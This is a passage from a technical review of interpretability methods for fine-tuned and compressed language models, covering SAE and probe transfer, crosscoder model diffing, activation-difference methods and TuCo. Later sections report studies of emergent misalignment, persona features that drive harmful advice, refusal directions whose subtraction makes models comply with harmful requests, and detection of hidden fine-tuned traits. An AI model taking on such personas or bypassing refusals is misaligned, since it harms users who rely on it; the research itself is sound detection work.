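In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and compared the original SAE with a "native" one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU, where lower is better) was 0.133 for the original SAE and 0.117 for the native one. But running the pruned model on the native SAE's reconstructions gave a loss of 3.297, compared with 3.234 for the original SAE and 3.125 with no SAE. In a test of whether features could be used to change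 one fact without changing others, the native SAE did better on facts about cities and the original did better on facts about Nobel prize winners. A native SAE is therefore a useful reference, but a reused one can sometimes do better.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied published SAEs to pruned Gemma models and measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 64 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely tokens.

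| Model | FVU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, unpruned | 0.011 | 64 |
| Half pruned with Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Half pruned by magnitude | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, unpruned | 0.267 | 410 |
| Half pruned with Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |
| Half pruned by magnitude | 0.533 | 303,290 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned by up to 50% with Wanda. For Gemma 3, this is true only of reconstruction. The SAE still explains almost 98% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, even though the model can no longer predict text. Its later layers no longer process those activations properly, and the FVU barely reflects this.

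The FVU values also depend heavily on the test setup. Gupte et al. and Borobia et al. both pruned half of Gemma 2 2B with Wanda and examined layer 12, but one study found an FVU of 0.133 and the other 0.373. Differences in the text or the SAE may explain the gap, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies.

Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the original and pruned models and counted how many features had a close match in both. With 30% of the weights removed by Wanda, 67% of the features in Gemma 3 and 79% in Gemma 2 had a match. But when they trained two SAEs on the *same* model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of features matched. They take the large difference as proof that the features survived pruning. However, the SAEs for the original and pruned models seem to have shared a random starting point, which could have produced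 part of the match. SAE features depend partly on how the SAE was trained, so the number that survive pruning is an unreliable measure of how much of the model is left.

### Carrying a tool through a map

Fine-tuning or compression can shift or rotate a model's activations, so that a tool built for the original model fails even though the information it reads is still there. An investigator can try to correct for this with a map between the two models' activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) assumes that if two models represent enough features as directions in similarly organised spaces, a simple map should carry those directions across.

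Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The models came from five families, and using each as the source for every other gave 11 × 10 = 110 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues ran the same prompts through both models of a pair and recorded the activations x in the source and y in the target. They then used ridge regression to find the matrix W that minimises

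Σ‖(y − ȳ) − (x − x̄)W‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the error in predicting the target's activations from the source's. The second term keeps the entries of W small so that the map doesn't memorise its training prompts. Its weight, λ, was chosen by testing the map on prompts left out of the fit. The training prompts are unlabelled, so fitting the map uses no information about which answers are correct or which reviews are favourable.

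Two of the tools only read information. The *correctness direction* comes from 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the source's average activation for the wrong answers from its activation for the correct answer. They then averaged these differences across the questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose activation lay furthest along this direction. They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The *sentiment probe* is the difference between the average activations for 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable film reviews.

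They scored the correctness direction by its recovery,

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E is accuracy and E₀ is the target's accuracy with no tool, when it simply picks the answer to which it gives the highest average probability per token. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 9B scores 43% with no tool and 82% with its own correctness direction. If a carried direction brought it to 73%, the recovery would be

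R = (73 − 43) / (82 − 43) = 30 / 39 ≈ 77%.

A carried direction that scored 39% would have a recovery of about −10%, because the model would have done better with no tool. Recovery becomes unstable when the native tool hardly helps, so Armstrong and colleagues left two small models out as targets on ARC and reported plain accuracy for sentiment. The averages in the table therefore describe transfer to models in which the native tool works.

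| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled examples of the task | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar examples from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

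The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the carried probes were just as good when the map included task examples. The control matters because a map fitted to the target could in principle make any direction useful, but it did not. Random directions created in the target also did no better than chance on sentiment, and they did worse than using no tool on both sets of questions.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to build each tool in the target from the same unlabelled examples, using the direction in which their activations varied most. This failed on ARC and left the sentiment probe about 22 points below the native one, so the source's labels had contributed information that this method did not find in the target's unlabelled activations. But on TruthfulQA the same method recovered 86% without a source model, which makes the 98% there less impressive.

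Transferring a tool to another model can save labelling work. A sentiment probe transferred using 10 unlabelled reviews scored within 3.6 points of the native probe, while one built in the target model from 10 labelled reviews scored 12.7 points below it. With 256 reviews, the two methods performed about equally well.

### What the map has to cover

The ARC results show why the choice of prompts matters so much. The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the correctness gain. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map had been fitted on questions alone.

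Armstrong and colleagues measure this problem with a *coverage score*. Let δ be the tool in the source, and let s be how much the map's training activations vary along a given direction. Ridge regression with penalty λ keeps a fraction s / (s + λ) of δ's component along that direction. This fraction is close to 1 when the activations vary a lot and 0 when they don't vary at all. The coverage score c is the length of the part of δ that is kept, divided by the length of δ. Suppose a tool of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along a direction with plenty of variation and 0.8 along one with none. The map keeps nearly all of the first component and none of the second, so c is about 0.6.

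They also prove a bound on the error. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, plus random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native tool satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the two models. With complete coverage, c = 1 and the tools point the same way. With c = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.8κ, which allows an angle of 53 degrees even in the best case and rules out nothing once κ reaches 1.25. The bound explains why better coverage should help, but it doesn't guarantee a good tool for any particular pair.

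The measurements follow the expected pattern. Adding task examples raised average coverage from 0.58 to 0.83 for ARC, from 0.64 to 0.93 for TruthfulQA and from 0.63 to 0.90 for sentiment. Over thousands of runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For sentiment, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the probe's accuracy relative to the native probe. Coverage did not generally predict which pairs of models would work best with a given map. To carry over a tool that reads the assistant's replies, the furniture shop would have to fit the map on replies, since fitting it on customers' questions alone could leave most of the tool uncovered.

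### From a base model to its own fine-tune

Most of the 110 pairs are not parent and child, and many pair models from competing companies. A smaller experiment by Armstrong and colleagues is closer to an application developer's situation. They added four base models (from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families) and transferred the correctness and sentiment tools between these and the instruction-tuned models. The table shows recovery when the source was a base model, with sentiment recovery measured from the 50% that guessing would achieve.

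| Tool | Map | To its own instruction-tuned version | To other instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Ordinary questions | 44% | 24% |
| ARC | With task examples | 80% | 88% |
| TruthfulQA | Ordinary questions | 85% | 72% |
| TruthfulQA | With task examples | 99% | 97% |
| Sentiment | Ordinary questions | 90% | 81% |
| Sentiment | With task examples | 101% | 93% |

The tools also worked in the other direction. When the map included task examples, tools carried from an instruction-tuned model back to its base model recovered 92% on ARC, 101% on TruthfulQA and 97% on sentiment. These results are encouraging for reuse, but they come from one run with at most four parent-and-child pairs (only two for ARC in the reverse direction).

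With ordinary questions, the tools worked better on a model's own descendant than on other models. With task examples, that advantage was small or absent. A tool that still works when moved to another model is therefore poor evidence that the second model inherited anything from the first. Models trained separately on similar text may learn similar representations of sentiment, just as they can learn the same stereotypes. So a successful probe would not show the shop whether its assistant's grasp of sentiment came from the starting model.

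Parent and child usually have activations of the same length, so an investigator can apply the parent's probe to the child unchanged, as the 2024 studies did with SAEs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman, who found that probes trained on base models often work on the instruction-tuned versions. If a probe works unchanged, the child still represents the property in nearly the same direction. If it works only through a map between the two models' activations, the child still has the information but may represent it in a different direction.

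### Whether the descendant still uses what the tool reads

Suppose the shop's starting model represents whether a reply is correct, and this representation affects how confident the reply sounds. Fine-tuning on old chats could change the later layers so that every reply sounds confident, while leaving the earlier representation as it was. A probe carried over from the starting model would be as accurate as before, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that correctness still affects how confident the assistant sounds. The correctness and sentiment results don't rule this out, because Armstrong and colleagues only read those directions and never changed them.

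They did intervene with a third tool, a direction that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the carried direction to the target's activations produced 54% of the native effect with the ordinary map and 102% with unlabelled task examples, while the controls produced at most 1%. The target's later layers evidently respond to the carried direction much as they do to the native one. But all the models in this test were instruction-tuned, because base models do not refuse reliably. The study's strongest causal evidence therefore does not cover the step from a base model to its descendant.

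The best direction for reading a concept with a probe can also differ from the best direction for steering the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this difference for truthfulness and sentiment in every model they studied. When they transferred probes and steering directions between models, the probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 pairs, the steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did. A probe's success in a new model therefore tends to overstate how well the same concept can be used to steer that model.

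*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows that steering results can be misleading without controls. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, which can cause bad behaviour well beyond programming. Within each model, subtracting a direction associated with this behaviour reduced it by 21 to 51 percentage points. Directions carried from other models by ridge regression reduced it by up to 46 points, but random directions did about as well, so the reduction alone is not evidence of successful transfer.

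Poor coverage might explain why Syed's maps lost whatever was specific to the behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues argue convincingly that it explains why earlier maps failed on new subject matter. Between their 11 models, maps fitted on one type of question usually predicted activations for other types worse than a plain average would, while a single map fitted on all nine types worked about as well as the specialised ones. But they did not retest Syed's direction, and coverage alone does not explain why random directions also suppressed the behaviour. Perhaps almost any large disturbance would suppress it, in which case even a perfect map could not have produced a clear result in Syed's test.

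Steering can also mislead as evidence of a shared mechanism, because a model may respond to an added direction that it never uses by itself. To find out whether a descendant still uses the original mechanism, an investigator has to identify the components that perform a computation in the parent, then switch off or replace the same components in the child. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes a 2024 study that traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property. The same components did this in the base model and its fine-tuned version, but more strongly after fine-tuning.

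## What does adaptation change inside a model?

*Model diffing* looks for what fine-tuning has changed in a model, whereas applying a tool developed on the starting model to the fine-tuned version shows what has stayed the same. The name comes from "diff" programs, which list the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than pretraining, so researchers hope that its changes are few enough to describe, even where they can't fully describe the model.

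### The case for comparing two versions

Most explanation methods examine one model at a time. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such methods cannot explain why a model behaves differently after an update, and that researchers should explain the difference itself. They speak of a behavioural shift when some measure B of a model's behaviour changes by more than a chosen threshold ε from one version to the next:

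|B(M_new) − B(M_old)| > ε.

Their invented example is a model that gives medical advice. In urgent cases, the pretrained model tells 80% of users to call for help at once. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%, and then adding a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the drop counts as a shift, so the investigator compares the model with and without the new prompt. An attribution method applied to the final version alone might highlight the words "mild" and "wait", but those words may have mattered just as much before the drop. Attribution scores from both versions on the same cases would show whether "mild" had gained influence and "chest pain" had lost it.

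Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten properties that a comparative explanation should have. For instance, it should include a placebo comparison to separate the effect of the update from the drift that any further training causes, and it should lead to a prediction testable by intervening in the model.

There is a good case for comparing an adapted model with its starting model when the behavior to be explained is a change. But a comparison leaves out whatever the two versions share. If the furniture shop's assistant and its starting model are equally overconfident, even a perfect list of their differences will not include overconfidence. Subtracting one unreliable attribution score from another also does not make the result reliable, so the value of a comparison depends heavily on how well the methods for finding differences work.

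### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. To compare a base model with its chat version, an investigator runs the same text through both and records their activations, x_base and x_chat, at the same layer. The crosscoder computes a single list of features from the pair,

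f = ReLU(E_base x_base + E_chat x_chat + b),

and then reconstructs each activation from that list with a separate decoder:

x̂_base = D_base f + c_base, and x̂_chat = D_chat f + c_chat.

Each feature therefore has one strength, which applies to both models, and two directions, d_base and d_chat. If a feature helps to describe only the chat model, training should shrink d_base until its length (its norm) is close to zero. Lindsey and colleagues compare the two lengths with the *relative decoder norm*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it as

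Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

They call a feature base-only if Δ is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. Suppose a feature that is active on refusals has length 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Then

Δ = ½ × (1 + (2.0 − 0.1) / 2.0) = ½ × 1.95 = 0.975,

and the feature counts as chat-only. With a length of 1.8 in the base model, Δ would be 0.55 and the feature would count as shared. With a length of 1.2, Δ would be 0.7, which falls between the bands and gets no label.

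Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. For model diffing, the model-specific features seemed to be a short list of what fine-tuning had added or removed, though most had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The relative decoder norm cannot detect such a change because it compares only the lengths of the decoder vectors.

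### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the way Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoder. To keep the list of active features short, they added a penalty to the reconstruction error:

λ × Σ f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where the sum runs over all features and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It can make a feature that both models have look like a new one in two ways.

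The penalty can remove a feature's smaller contribution. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a feature contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation but only 0.15 to the base model's. If the crosscoder leaves out the base model's part, the squared error rises by 0.15² = 0.0225. If it keeps that part, the penalty rises by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Leaving it out adds less to the loss, so d_base goes to zero and the feature looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this *complete shrinkage*.

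The penalty is also no higher when the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. A single feature with length 1 in both models adds λf × (1 + 1) = 2λf to the penalty, and two separate features, one for each model, add λf + λf = 2λf. A concept that was always in both models can therefore appear as one chat-only and one base-only feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions, and they call this splitting *latent decoupling*.

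One test for both problems takes the chat direction of a supposedly new feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model and divides the base model's β by the chat model's. If β is 0.6 for the base model and 0.8 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.75, and the feature is hardly new. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that the original kind of crosscoder labelled chat-only failed a test of this sort.

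They fix this with BatchTopK, a version that drops the penalty and lets the crosscoder use only a fixed number of features per batch of text, choosing those with the strongest effect. Training then no longer penalizes a small d_base, and splitting a concept in two wastes some of the limited feature slots. Most of the features labelled chat-only with BatchTopK passed the same test, and they were also easier to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's own feelings, and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

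Minder and colleagues then checked whether these features account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat directions of selected features, and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. On the first few tokens of a reply, the half of the selected features with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original crosscoder, ranking features by relative decoder norm did not help identify the ones that mattered.

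Even the good crosscoder captures only part of the change. All its features together closed 78% of the gap on those first tokens but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captures. The change is also concentrated on the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on these tokens. Using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else worked about as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

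Minder and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the method. A crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that now activates in different situations.

### Small changes and unrelated models

The shop's fine-tune would probably change much less than the step from base model to chat model does. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why crosscoders have trouble capturing differences between models. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once, while a model-specific feature reduces it in only one. When places in the dictionary are scarce, a model-specific feature gets a place only if it is active very often, and it then tends to mix several unrelated meanings. In their comparisons, such features were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones. The researchers set aside a small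 group of features that must be shared and gave them a lower penalty, to capture what the models have in common. Most of the remaining model-specific features then had a single recognisable meaning.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train the crosscoder on the difference itself. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and add a second error term,

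‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old) z‖²,

where x_old and x_new are the activations before and after fine-tuning and z contains only the other 80% of the features. A change that is too small to affect the ordinary reconstruction error now has an error term of its own. Some of the training text consists of replies that one or other of the two models wrote to general prompts, because the effects of fine-tuning are likely to appear there.

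Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking. They counted a method as successful if, for at least one of the three most model-specific features, the texts that activated the feature matched the peculiarity and adding or subtracting its direction changed the model's behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, the method of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them). To check for false differences, Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an identical copy. They used a simpler score, the share of a feature's total length that belongs to one model, which is 0.5 for a perfectly shared feature. All the scores lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences.

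Crosscoders can also compare models that have no common ancestor. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. They first align the two models' activations, because different models split text into different tokens. Comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's account of sensitive events, and a Llama feature that controls claims of American superiority.

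In this design, a feature in Qwen's part of the dictionary has length zero in Llama by construction, so the relative decoder norm is no longer informative. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead use a linear map to carry the feature's direction into the other model, steer both models, and have a third model judge how similar the effects are. By this test, their features were more often exclusive to one model than those of a standard crosscoder. On artificial data with known differences, the divided dictionary found more of them but also generally produced more false positives.

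A comparison like this could help the furniture shop if it wanted to move its assistant to another company's model. But it would be of little use for finding where a difference came from, since two unrelated models differ in everything from their pretraining text onwards.

### Average differences on unrelated text

The Activation Difference Lens, described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025), is much simpler and needs no dictionary. It runs 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, subtracts the activations at the middle layer, and averages the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning data, and five tokens are too few to establish much of a subject, so the averages could easily have been meaningless.

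To turn it into words, they insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a given word, and record the word that comes out. They also use it to steer the model while the model answers everyday requests. One model had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. The words that came out included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about cat coffee.

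The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven starting models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and the last was the cat lover. An AI agent (a version of GPT-5) received the words and the steered answers and had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. It could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a few questions. Other agents could not see the activations but could ask up to 50 questions. A separate model graded the agents' answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general subject.

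| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

(The 1% cannot be a simple share of the 33 models, since one model is 3%.) The agents with access to the differences clearly did better, but even they missed the details for most models.

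Minder, Slocum and colleagues argue that this impressive result owes more to the test models than to the method. Every document in such a training set concerns the same narrow subject, so the model can reduce its error a little by leaning towards that subject whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with its value from before fine-tuning. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of the three, as one would expect if the trace is a kind of overfitting.

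The trace also mostly goes away when the training data is more varied. Adding even one ordinary web text for every ten of the 40,000 documents of false facts made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models generally still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly, and a small Llama model learned much less.

That matters for anyone who hopes to use these methods on ordinary products. General chat training left little or no readable trace, and fine-tuning on a broad specialist field left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. The furniture shop's old chats are all about furniture, so the Activation Difference Lens might well reveal that the assistant was trained on furniture, which the shop already knows. The 60-day return period is one detail among thousands, and nothing in these experiments suggests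 that an average over unrelated text would show it. Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes come from the same kinds of narrowly trained model, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Comparing the answers alone

A company could also compare the old and new versions without looking inside them, by giving both the same questions and asking another model to describe how the answers differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares this approach with one based on sparse autoencoders, using the same answers to 1,000 real user prompts for both. In the first, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers. A program then groups similar notes and has each group summarised as a claim, such as "the new version uses more tables". In the second, a separate "reader" model processes all the answers, and the researchers look for features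 inside the reader that are active more often on one version's text.

Kempf and colleagues checked each claim on 500 new prompts. A claim's *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one version, and its *accuracy* is the share of those prompts on which the claim is right about which version that is. The plain and feature-based methods scored about equally on both measures. The plain method's claims described behaviour in more general terms, while the feature-based claims were often about particular characters or words. For example, when Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the plain method's claim was that the newer one used tables to organise information, and the feature-based claim was that it used more "|" and "-" characters. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, appearing in 13.9%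 of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

This study shows how much an investigator can learn from models' answers alone. Because the reader model sees only text, the study does not test whether examining the compared models' internals is worth the effort. Both approaches failed on a Gemma model that researchers had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the text of the model's answers, and few of the prompts gave it a chance to. Both approaches instead found that the answers had become shorter and worse, which was true but only a side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals might have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

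In the Activation Difference Lens experiments, internal evidence worked much better than questioning, but the models' training had left an unusually strong trace. For an ordinary product update, it makes sense to begin by comparing answers, which takes little effort and can produce claims that people can check.

### A small fine-tune with broad effects

Some narrow fine-tunes make a model behave badly in areas unrelated to their training data, as Syed's training on insecure code did. Betley and others (2025) described this effect and called it *emergent misalignment*. Turner and others (2025) reproduced it in models of different sizes and designs. For example, a company might train an assistant on careless financial tips and then find that it also gives harmful answers about other things.

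Such a change can be hard to notice. Kempf and colleagues examined a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The claim that the model gives unethical or dangerous advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The drop in its average answer length, from 496 tokens to 68, was much more visible.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model (Wang and others, 2025). According to Kassem and colleagues, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the model before and after fine-tuning and searched about 1,000 of the features whose activity had changed most. Some of these features correspond to *personas*, the kinds of character a text might come from, and could control the misalignment. They existed before the fine-tuning but became reliably active only after it. This offers a plausible reason why training on one subject affects answers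 about others. Training on bad financial advice could strengthen a general tendency to write like somebody who gives bad advice, which would also affect answers about medicine or sport.

Kassem and colleagues found something similar with Delta-Crosscoder. In models trained on bad financial, medical or sporting advice, one feature was most active on text about manipulation, sexual role-play and cryptocurrency speculation. Adding its direction made the fine-tuned models behave worse and also produced harmful answers in the models from before fine-tuning. When they steered the model trained on bad medical advice, it often suggested risky investments instead, which again points to something broader than the subject of the training data. A second feature controlled refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

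Adding the main feature to the original models increased bad behaviour more than subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced it. One direction may therefore be enough to produce the behaviour, while other factors help sustain it. At least the Llama and Gemma "base" models in these tests were already instruction-tuned, so the direction could have come from pretraining or from earlier post-training.

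### New abilities or existing ones

The persona features suggest, as earlier work did, that fine-tuning mostly selects from what a model already contains. Minder and colleagues summarise Jain and others (2024) as finding that fine-tuning changes the weight given to existing components, and Prakash and others (2024) as finding that it strengthens existing circuits. Neither result rules out that longer or different training creates something new, which researchers have debated since 2025, mainly about reinforcement learning.

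Much of the argument concerns *pass@k*, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the problems in a test, but each attempt at one of those has only a 5% chance of success. After reinforcement learning, the model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 70% and the base model 4.5%. With 100 attempts, the base model's chance on a problem it can solve is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%, so it scores about 89%, while the trained model still scores 70%. Yue and others (2025) found this kind of pattern in real models and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing solutions more reliable. Yuan and others (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They taught models two functions, f and g, withheld every example of the combination f(g(x)), and found that reinforcement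 learning could teach it.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the question in chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Success at the first attempt rose throughout, while the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly changed for the larger models.

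Shen and colleagues also found that a model's error in predicting human games after pretraining predicted well how it would perform on puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion weights that they trained on mathematical text. A gain that appears during reinforcement learning can therefore depend heavily on pretraining, so it is misleading to credit reinforcement learning with the whole gain.

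No finite number of attempts can distinguish a very rare solution from an impossible one. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring, before training starts, whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts and whether it can carry out each step when given the steps one at a time.

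Suppose the furniture shop wants its assistant to decide whether a return is within the deadline. The assistant has to find the delivery date, find the time limit and count the days since delivery. If it sometimes gets the answer right, reinforcement learning can make it do so more often. If it can do each step but never combines them, there may be no correct answers to reward, and this training may achieve nothing until the shop supplies some worked examples. If it cannot count days, it needs to learn that first.

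Qu tested part of this on artificial tasks with three small language models. Some models that had mastered every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked combinations fixed this, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. These results are weak evidence about commercial assistants, but a developer could make the two measurements before paying for any training, since they need only the starting model and some test questions.

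## How much of a single answer comes from fine-tuning?

Model diffing describes what fine-tuning changed across many texts, but the furniture shop wants to know how much its own fine-tuning contributed to one wrong answer about mattresses. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) propose measuring this as a percentage, the *Tuning Contribution* (TuCo).

### Splitting each layer's output

Each layer of a language model adds its output to the activation it receives. If x_l is the activation that enters layer l and f is the function the layer computes, the next layer receives x_l + f(x_l).

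To calculate TuCo, an investigator runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt and saves the activation that enters each layer. The matching layer of the pretrained model then processes the same activation. Its output is the *pretraining component*, and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the *fine-tuning component*:

P_l = f_pretrained(x_l), and F_l = f_tuned(x_l) − f_pretrained(x_l).

The two add up to exactly what the fine-tuned layer produced, whatever kind of training changed it. The investigator then sums each component over all layers, at the last token of the prompt only, because the model predicts its next token from there. If the two sums are P and F,

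TuCo = |F| / (|P| + |F|),

where |·| is the L1 norm, the sum of a vector's entries with their minus signs removed. For a model with two layers and two numbers per activation, the calculation might look like this:

| Layer | Pretrained layer's output | Fine-tuned layer's output | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Sum | P = (6, 2) | (7, 3) | F = (1, 1) |

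Here |P| = 8 and |F| = 2, so TuCo is 2 / (8 + 2), or 20%.

Calculating TuCo takes about as much computing as running two models once each, but it requires both sets of weights. The shop cannot do this if it reaches its model only through an online service. If the shop uses its starting model as the "pretrained" one, the pretraining component also includes the developer's post-training.

The score also covers only the first token of the reply, because it is calculated at the last token of the prompt. To score the "60", the shop would have to add the earlier words of the reply to the prompt and calculate again.

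### Turning the fine-tuning component up and down

To find out whether the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α at every layer, much as users of image generators set the strength of a LoRA adapter:

x_(l+1) = x_l + P_l + αF_l.

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary fine-tuned model. They tried seven values from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine models with up to 13 billion weights. For each test, they chose the best α on four fifths of the questions and measured its effect on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that each question was held out once.

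One set of tests asked 1,000 yes-or-no questions on each of 23 stated views and traits, such as support for gun rights. Choosing α to increase agreement raised it by an average of 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model, while choosing α to reduce agreement lowered it by 2.3 to 13.3 points. The paper's text mentions falls of up to 25%, but its detailed results do not support that figure. Agreement with Christianity rose by 30.5 points in Llama 2 7B and 15 in Llama 2 13B, but only 0.5 in Zephyr Gemma. When Llama 2 7B wrote out its opinion of strict immigration policies, it avoided taking a side at α values of 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and mainly its opening words changed.

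Nuti and colleagues' experiment shows that the fine-tuning component pushes Llama 2 13B towards answers that reflect Christian beliefs. They infer that these beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data. The experiment doesn't show this, because fine-tuning can change answers on subjects that are absent from its data, as emergent misalignment demonstrates.

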